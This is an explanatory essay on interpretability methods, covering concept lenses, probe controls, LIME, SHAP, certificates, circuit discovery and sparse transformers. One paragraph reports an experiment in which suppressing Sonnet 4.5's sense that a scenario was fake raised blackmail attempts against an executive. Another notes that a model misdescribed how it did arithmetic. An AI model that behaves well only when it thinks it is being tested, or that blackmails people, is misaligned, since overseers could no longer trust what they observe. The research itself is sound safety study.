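Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

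They repeated this with 50 questions that had an unstated middle step. Swapping the concept in that step produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the network uses the concept to compute the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" direction might contain a trace of "8" and the swap changes the answer directly.

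Another experiment shows that a network can use a signal for one task but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, and the lens listed the name of the language whatever task followed. When they replaced the "Spanish" signal with the "French" one, the model named French as the language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have tracked the language in some other way.

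### How much of the network the lens covers

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they may account for more of the behaviour, because a small signal can have large effects. In a test with 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to find the activation pattern for each unstated concept. They then split each pattern into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part held only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they kept the word part fixed in later layers.

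They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The lens therefore captures much of the multi-step reasoning that the model doesn't write out, but little of its routine processing. It also misses concepts that have no single-word name, and some of its lists make no sense to people.

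One result resembles the forum commenter's hopeful example of a signal that tracks whether an AI system is in a test. In a scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these and related words cut the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 trials, though the model still declined in the other 93%. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the word directions, so a list with no suspicious words would not prove that a model is safe.

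### Signals in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 regions contain only noise and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 will look significant.

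Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has similar problems. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones. A probe could still predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. An untrained network still turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn which patterns go with words like "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues cite similar false findings from methods that highlight important inputs, search for circuits or match a network to a proposed algorithm.

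Their remedy is to repeat the analysis on networks with the same layout but new random weights. If *m* of *B* random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *m*)/(*B* + 1)

A low p-value means that random networks rarely match the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matched the trained one, the p-value would rise to about 0.095 and the result would not be statistically significant. This makes the test strict for a single result, but 20 networks are too few when researchers test many layers. A standard correction for twelve layers would require at least 239 random networks.

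Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT. None passed this test, though those at later layers came closer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, passed only in the middle layers. If a probe fails, its accuracy is no evidence that training put the signal there, though the trained network may still use sentiment. Passing doesn't show that the network uses the signal.

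The check matters less for a result like the spider swap, because a random network cannot answer the question and so could hardly switch from one animal's correct answer to another's. But even when an effect is real, the network may have other routes to the same answer. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then to report how uncertain the result is.

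### Prediction and explanation

Whether a reliable correlate explains a system or only predicts it depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simpler model that people can use to answer a chosen set of questions about a system, and that is valuable because it helps them predict and control the system's behavior. By this standard, a probe that reliably detects deception is a modest explanation. A direction is a better explanation if altering it also changes the output in the expected way, because people can then use it to predict what would happen if the signal were different.

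In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) take the more demanding new mechanist view, which requires an explanation to identify the parts and activities behind a behaviour. A deception probe doesn't meet this requirement, however accurate it is, because it gives a score without showing how the network produces a lie.

The spider experiment falls between these views. It shows that the answer depended on the concept of a spider, which is a reasonable answer to why the model said 8 and not 6. It doesn't show how the network got from webs to spiders, or from spiders to 8. A probe without an intervention explains less, because the network might have given the same answer without the signal. It seems fair to call the probe's result a prediction and the swap's result a partial explanation of one answer.

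Physicists know why the pressure of a gas depends on an average, so they can predict when the gas law will fail. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a deception probe works, so its users can find its limits only by testing it on new cases.

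## Explaining a single decision

Steve, the bank customer, asked about only one decision, so an analyst can answer him without a model that matches the bank's software in every case. Several popular methods change Steve's details, record the limit the software gives each altered version, and build an explanation from the results, without looking inside the software.

Suppose a bank's software uses only two *features*, or items of the input: whether an applicant has a job and whether they own a home. Steve has both, so his limit is $14,000.

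| | No home | Home |
|---|---|---|
| No job | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Job | $8,000 | $14,000 |

### Fitting a line around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model near a single input:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some features removed at random. In a text this means deleting words, and in a photograph it means greying out patches.
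2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Give each result a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the results, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

Steve has only four possible versions. Suppose his real details get a weight of 1, each version with one feature missing gets 1/2, and the version with neither gets 1/4. The best fit is then roughly

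limit = $200 + $8,700 × job + $4,700 × home

where job and home are each 1 or 0. This gives Steve $13,600, which is close. But losing his job would actually cost him $10,000, not $8,700. Owning a home is worth more to someone with a job, and a weighted sum cannot express that, so it compromises between Steve and applicants unlike him. With weights of 1/10 and 1/100 for the altered versions, the figure for the job rises to about $9,600. The explanation therefore depends on what the analyst counts as near.

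Even so, one such explanation can be very informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of new examples right. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who read the explanation could tell that the classifier would do badly on text from elsewhere, which was not apparent from its accuracy.

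LIME can fail if it removes the wrong kind of feature. For example, greying out patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". LIME also fails if the model is far from linear even close to the input, although an analyst can detect this by measuring how well the line fits the altered copies. Chance also affects the explanation, because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that sampling makes LIME's explanations uncertain enough to need attention.

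### Rao's theorem about neighbourhoods

Rao offers a theorem to justify methods like LIME. It covers the same smooth functions as his global result, and *L* again limits how fast the output can change. He claims that on the order of log(*Lr*/δ) bits are enough for an explanation that only has to be accurate to within δ inside a ball of radius *r* around one input. The number of inputs, *d*, does not appear in this formula, whereas his global bound grew exponentially with it.

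The proof has two cases. If *r* is at most δ/*L*, the output changes by no more than δ anywhere in the ball, so the explanation can give the output at the centre and stop. Storing that one number to the necessary precision takes few bits. (Rao's formula cannot be right here, since log(*Lr*/δ) is then zero or negative, but the proof itself uses log(*L*/δ).)

If the ball is larger, Rao divides it into about (*Lr*/δ)ᵈ subregions, each small enough for a single value. His program finds the subregion that contains an input and returns that subregion's value. He counts the bits needed to specify *r*, δ and *L*, but not the bits needed to store the values, although he counted those in his global theorem, where they made up almost the entire length. With ten inputs, *L* = 1, δ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, there are about 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, subregions, each with its own value.

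The claim for larger balls is also false. A large enough ball contains every possible input, so a local explanation within it is a global one. If the theorem held for such a ball, the function with a random bump or dip in each of 1,024 boxes would have a very short description, which the counting argument rules out.

The proof therefore covers only the case in which one constant is enough. This result is weak because a constant includes no features, so it amounts to telling Steve that applicants almost identical to him would get almost the same limit. LIME's line is more useful because it gives the effect of each feature, but Rao's theorem does not show whether a line fits well, which depends on the particular model.

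### Dividing an output among its features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a *feature attribution* method. SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between the output being explained and a baseline, usually the model's average output. It calculates the shares with a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort.

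Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The average limit is $7,000, so SHAP has to divide the remaining $7,000 of Steve's limit between his job and his home. It reveals his features one at a time and records how the expected limit changes. Among applicants with a job, the average is $11,000, so learning about the job first adds $4,000, and learning about the home then adds $3,000. Among homeowners, the average is $9,000, so in the other order the home adds $2,000 and the job adds $5,000. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

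| Order | Share for the job | Share for the home |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Home first | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Average (SHAP) | $4,500 | $2,500 |

With many features there are too many orders to try, so programs estimate the averages from samples.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the analyst has decided what a missing feature means, only one way of dividing the output has these three properties: (1) the shares and the baseline add up to the output; (2) a missing feature gets nothing; and (3) if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share does not fall. They also show that LIME produces these shares if it uses a particular set of weights instead of its usual ones. For Steve, these weights make the line pass exactly through his own limit and the limit of someone with neither feature. The job then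 gets $8,000 and the home $4,000.

Those figures differ from $4,500 and $2,500 because the baseline has changed from the average applicant to one without a job or a home. Each division is correct for its baseline, but neither gives the $10,000 that Steve would lose if he lost his job.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often use attributions to answer that sort of question. They read a positive share as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a share of zero as a sign that the feature does not matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is safe in general.

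Their theorem covers attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

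A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose a limit depends only on income, Steve earns $50,000 and has a limit of $14,000, and the baseline is an applicant who earns $20,000 and has a limit of $8,000. Any complete method must give income a share of $6,000, the difference between the two limits. One version of the software might raise the limit steadily with income. Another might set the highest limit at an income of $45,000 and lower limits above that, perhaps because the bank wants richer customers to take a different product. If both versions produce these two limits, Steve's income has the same share in both, but a pay rise would increase his limit in one and lower it in the other.

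Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any behaviour near an input with any share, because its behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce that share. This assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as those a moderately large neural network can represent. A rule that uses shares to tell whether a pay rise would help therefore cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing with a biased coin. For example, if it is guaranteed to be right at least 70% of the time for models where the rise would help, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 30% of the time for the others.

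The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not imply that attributions mislead people half the time in practice. Someone who knew that the bank never lowers a limit as income rises could rule out the second version. Attributions are also reliable for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues found similar failures on average. In one family of simple curves, the sign of the share did not match the direction of the model's slope for between a quarter and a half of the models.

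They also trained networks on five datasets of tables and three of images, and tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The first question matters to customers like Steve, and the second to a hospital that suspects its model relies on a watermark in an X-ray. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The slope is provably reliable for tiny changes to the input because it measures how they affect the output.

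They advise stating the question precisely and then testing the model itself on many altered inputs. Steve's question about his job takes a single run. Checking whether an output responds to a feature anywhere in a range takes more runs, but if the output can change only so fast, any noticeable response must cover enough of the range for random trials to find it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity to ten features at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this method won't work for every question.

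### Certificates

Steve might also want to know which facts were enough to determine his limit. A *certificate* is a set of input features whose values alone determine the system's output on a given input. If {job, home, no missed payments} is a certificate for a $14,000 limit, everyone who matches Steve on those three facts gets $14,000. Unlike LIME's line, a certificate has an explicit scope and no error within it. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) points out that smaller certificates cover more inputs.

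Certificates can be tiny compared with the input. For example, a selector might have 1,034 yes/no features, where the first ten form an address and the output is the value of whichever of the other 1,024 the address picks out. Eleven features are enough to settle any one decision, namely the ten address bits and the data bit they point to. No smaller set is enough. If we leave out one address bit, either of two data bits could be the one selected, so we need both and the total is still 11. If we leave out two address bits, we need four data bits, for a total of 12.

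The selector as a whole is also easy to describe, so it does not show that local explanations can be short when global ones are long. But suppose an engineer sets the 1,024 data bits by coin toss and builds them into the machine, leaving only the address as input. The selector is then the random table from the counting argument. It almost certainly has no short description, yet at most ten features determine any one of its decisions.

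A decision can have many certificates. Under the rule "yes if at least six of the ten inputs are yes", there are 210 smallest certificates when all ten inputs are yes, because any six of them guarantee that output. Each is a correct explanation, but someone who saw only one might wrongly conclude that the other four inputs were irrelevant. A certificate also doesn't show what would change the output. Changing any one of its six inputs here would leave nine yeses, so the output would still be yes.

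### Finding certificates efficiently

Finding a certificate can be much harder than using one. To check that 11 features settle the output of an unknown system with 1,034, we might have to try all 2¹⁰²³ settings of the rest. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) make the task manageable by accepting a small error. They look for a set of features that leaves the output unchanged with probability at least 1 − ε when the other features take random values. This can also make the explanation much shorter, since one feature may settle an output 99% of the time even if the complete list is needed to settle it every time.

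Blanc and colleagues' algorithm builds a certificate one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that, once known, makes the output most stable when the remaining features change at random. An earlier method, Anchors, adds whichever feature most increases the chance of getting the output right. This can fill the certificate with irrelevant features, a problem that Blanc and colleagues' algorithm avoids. Suppose there are a thousand features, and the output is yes when exactly one of two particular features is yes. Knowing either of those two alone leaves the output as uncertain as before, so Anchors scores them no higher than the other 998 and might include every irrelevant feature.

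For most inputs, the algorithm provably finds a nearly certain explanation whose length depends on the average size of the system's exact certificates and the chosen error rates, but not on the total number of features. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of features. The algorithm only requires the ability to run the system on inputs of its choice.

The guarantee is loose. The proof's bound on length grows with the sixth power of the average certificate size, even before allowing for the error rates. For the selector, 11⁶ is about 1.8 million, far more than the 1,034 features there are to list. The algorithm may do far better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

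The proof also assumes that every feature is yes or no and that all combinations are equally likely. Blanc and colleagues give these assumptions as their main limitation. Real features are rarely like this. If each pixel in a black-and-white picture took a random value, nearly every picture would look like static, so a set of pixels that determines the output 99% of the time on static might do so much less often on photographs.

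### From certificates to a decision tree

A classical result shows that if every decision has a short certificate, we can, in a sense, combine the certificates into an explanation of the whole system. Suppose *C*₁ features are enough to certify any yes, and *C*₀ features are enough to certify any no. Then some decision tree gives the right answer on every input after at most *C*₀ × *C*₁ questions, each about one feature.

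The proof relies on the fact that every yes-certificate shares at least one feature with every no-certificate. If some pair shared none, an input could match both, and its output would have to be both yes and no. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) also uses this fact.

The tree can therefore work in rounds, as in the procedure that *Complexity Measures on the Symmetric Group and Beyond* (2020) adapts to other kinds of input. In each round, it picks a yes-certificate that is consistent with the answers so far and checks all its unknown features, which takes at most *C*₁ questions. If they all match the certificate, the output is yes. Otherwise, the round has revealed at least one new feature of every no-certificate that remains possible. Each no-certificate has at most *C*₀ features, so the output is known after at most *C*₀ rounds.

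For the selector, both certificate sizes are 11, so the bound is 121 questions. The best tree needs only 11 questions, ten for the address and one for the data bit.

A tree that asks few questions about each input can still be very large. Each question splits a branch in two, so the selector's 11-question tree has 2,048 leaves, and a full tree of depth 121 would have more than 10³⁶. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) notes that a tree of depth *d* can ask about a different feature at each of its 2ᵈ − 1 questions. As with Bressan and colleagues' fixed-depth trees, a person can follow one path but may be unable to read them all.

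The bound also requires every input to have a short certificate. If certificates are short only on average, a theorem by Clifford Smyth still guarantees a fairly shallow tree, as long as the tree is allowed to be wrong on a small fraction of inputs. Blanc and colleagues build on this theorem to explain individual decisions. Each explanation is a path through the same large tree, which approximates the system, and their algorithm computes only the path it needs. The explanations are therefore consistent with one another, even when the tree is too large to construct.

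Each LIME explanation holds only near its own input, so a feature that matters there may not matter elsewhere. To give people some idea of the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the important features. In their experiments, non-experts used LIME's explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better on new data. A few well-chosen explanations can therefore help people judge a whole model, though they may all miss a fault that appears only on unusual inputs.

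### When the global question is easier to compute

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that whether questions about one decision are easier for a computer than questions about all of them depends on the type of model and on the question. They ask for the smallest certificate for a single decision and, globally, for the smallest set of features that is a certificate for *every* input, so the features outside it never affect the output.

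| Model | Smallest certificate for one decision | Smallest set that settles every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Fast" means the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. For a *coNP-complete* problem, the same is true of a proof that the answer is no. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder.

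In a linear model, a computer can calculate how much each feature contributes to one decision and add features to the certificate, largest contribution first, until the remaining features could not change the result. It is harder to determine whether a feature matters globally, because even one with a tiny weight can tip the result if the others ever balance closely enough. Checking whether they can is like searching a long list of numbers for some that add up to a given total.

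The order reverses for trees and networks. One decision can have exponentially many minimal certificates, like the 210 in the voting example, and finding the smallest may mean searching through them. For a network, even checking one candidate is coNP-complete. But Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal global set, which consists of every feature that can affect a decision. A program can find it by going through the features once and discarding each one that isn't needed.

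Checking whether a feature is necessary to a network's decision is easier for one input than for all inputs. A feature is *necessary* if every certificate for the decision includes it, which is true exactly when changing that feature alone would change the output. For one input, a computer can check this by running the network twice. Checking whether the feature is necessary for every possible input is coNP-complete.

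These results concern worst-case computing time, not how much a person would learn from the answer. For example, the global set for the selector contains all 1,034 features, since each affects the output on some input. That list is correct, but it doesn't show that the first ten features select among the others.

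## Explaining one behaviour of a language model

Steve's question was about a single decision. Researchers can also ask how a network carries out one behaviour, such as closing a bracket or choosing the right name, on all the inputs where it occurs. Their successes are the strongest counterexamples to pessimism about large networks, because they show that a person can follow some of the internal steps of a network far too large to describe in full. They don't contradict the argument's conclusion, which is about whole systems.

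### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers usually look for the circuit, or small part of a network, behind a behaviour in four steps:

1. Choose a narrow behaviour, write many prompts that produce it, and choose a measure of how strongly it occurs.
2. Work backwards from the output. Replace one part's activations with those from a different prompt, and record how much the measure changes. Then look for the earlier parts that influence the ones that matter.
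3. Work out what each important part does, for example by checking which words it responds to.
4. Remove everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Then remove the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears.

The result of removing a part of the model depends on how it is removed. Suppose a part outputs 10 when the right name is Mary and 12 when it is John. Setting the output to 0 would give later layers a value they never normally receive, and they might fail for that reason alone. Setting it to the average, 11, removes the information about which name is right but keeps the output in its usual range. Researchers call this *mean ablation*.

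### Choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used this approach on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model was given prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". It scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The two scores differed by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as likely as the wrong one.

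One way to do this task is to list the names, cross out any that appear twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that together do something very similar:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Previous token | At the word after the first "John", records that "John" came before it |
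| Induction | Uses that record to pass on the position of the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition | Carries this information to the end of the prompt and steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" to the output if the name movers are missing |

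The researchers found the name movers by replacing each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution when the same sentence contained three unrelated names. For three heads, this greatly reduced the difference between the scores. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

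They then removed all the other heads by mean ablation. The difference between the scores fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of its original value, so the right name was still about 22 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, each only at certain positions in the text.

However, Wang and colleagues left in place the *MLP layers*, the layers of ordinary units that sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Removing all but the first MLP layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not enough by themselves. The explanation doesn't cover what the MLP layers contribute.

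When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the difference between the scores fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, unexpectedly began to copy the name instead. They suspect that this redundancy comes from a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

Redundancy makes the 87% figure less informative. If a network contains two copies of the same circuit, either copy can reproduce the behaviour, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. When they removed heads at random or one class at a time, the two stayed similar. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original difference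 of 3.56.

They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, but it did worse than the larger circuit when they removed whole classes of heads. Choosing between the two on fidelity alone would have favoured the less complete circuit.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict which prompts might confuse the model. Because the circuit relies on one name appearing twice, a prompt that repeats both names should cause mistakes. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the mistakes. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. On the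 confusing prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the explanation had not covered.

A later audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports that GPT-2 small gets only about 80% of these prompts right. The difference from Wang and colleagues' result may be due to scoring, since they compared only the two names. The right name had an average probability of just 49%, so other words were often likely too. Their circuit explains why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it outputs a name at all.

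### Writing towards a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied a more automated method to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports their findings, and a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers. The substitute has 30 million features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and later ones. Training penalises the substitute for errors and for having many features active at once. On average, about 235 features are active at each position in the text. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that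 activate it.

The researchers then draw an *attribution graph* for a given prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. A feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1. The researchers delete the features and connections that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

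In one experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The researchers tested this by changing the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the probability of "green" as the last word rose, but only if they made the change at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words, helping to produce "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

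The team then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that the features can determine how a line ends. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that the model was already using such features in the original couplet, because it removes features that were already there. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the features in the others or the model does not always plan ahead.

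Another experiment used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so an explanation that gave only the route through Texas would be correct but incomplete.

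The model's own account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, it used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5. Only 95 fits both. When asked how it got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts with no obvious sums. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. An explanation researchers worked out on simple sums therefore also gave the right prediction in a very different setting.

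### What the attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that the successful cases they published are a biased sample. They also say that even in these cases, their explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The graphs are based on a *replacement model*, in which the features stand in for the MLP layers. For each prompt, the researchers add corrections that make this model's output exactly match the original model's. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the features are right. The graph shows each correction as an *error node*, which nobody can interpret.

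Without the corrections, the replacement is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the output of the MLP layers with an average error of about 22%.

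Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for malware with misspellings and odd capital letters, and Claude refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Claude had recognised the request.

The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that a head copied a word from earlier in the text, but not why the head attended to that word. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model then predicted it. For a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly connects the answer "B" to the correct option but leaves out how the model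 identified that option as correct. The 2022 study explained more here because attention was its main subject.

Even when the replacement model gives the right output, it may compute it differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They therefore trust experiments on the original model, like the one with "rabbit", more than the graphs.

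The graphs are also large, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections for a single prompt, even after the researchers have removed the less important parts. The neat diagrams with a few labelled boxes simplify these graphs further. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for a simple prompt. That supports the pessimistic view of complete explanations, but a small part of the graph was enough to predict how changing a few features would change the end of the poem.

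### Networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network that is less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections.

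The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or *dense*, networks that predicted code equally well overall. The model could still do a task when everything outside the circuit was removed, but did much worse when only the circuit was removed.

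The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, which are individual units or channels, and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. This explanation accounts for every weight in the circuit, unlike the explanation of the name-choosing circuit.

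A circuit for closing lists in Python provides an even better test, because it let the researchers predict mistakes. The model must write one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a cutoff.

Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the cutoff is 0.15. After ten pieces of text, a simple list has an average of 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested one has 2/10 = 0.2, so the model gets both right. But after 40 pieces, the nested list's average is 2/40 = 0.05, so we would expect the model to write one bracket instead of two. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake by raising a simple list's average from 0.1 to 0.2.

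Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the full model, not just in the circuit. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it correctly predicted what the network would do on inputs unlike those the researchers used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. But the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones.

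Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuit that tracks whether a Python variable holds text or a set of items was harder to separate from the rest of the network. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

For existing dense models, they propose training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark after an opening double one. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the change had the expected effect, but it was weaker. The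 dense and sparse models had only four layers each.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examines single weights instead of whole circuits. In a dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In the sparse networks, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense networks. Most weights in a sparse network are zero and need no explanation. The comparison covered only small models, none close to the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

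### Several circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed *exclusive or*, which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes.

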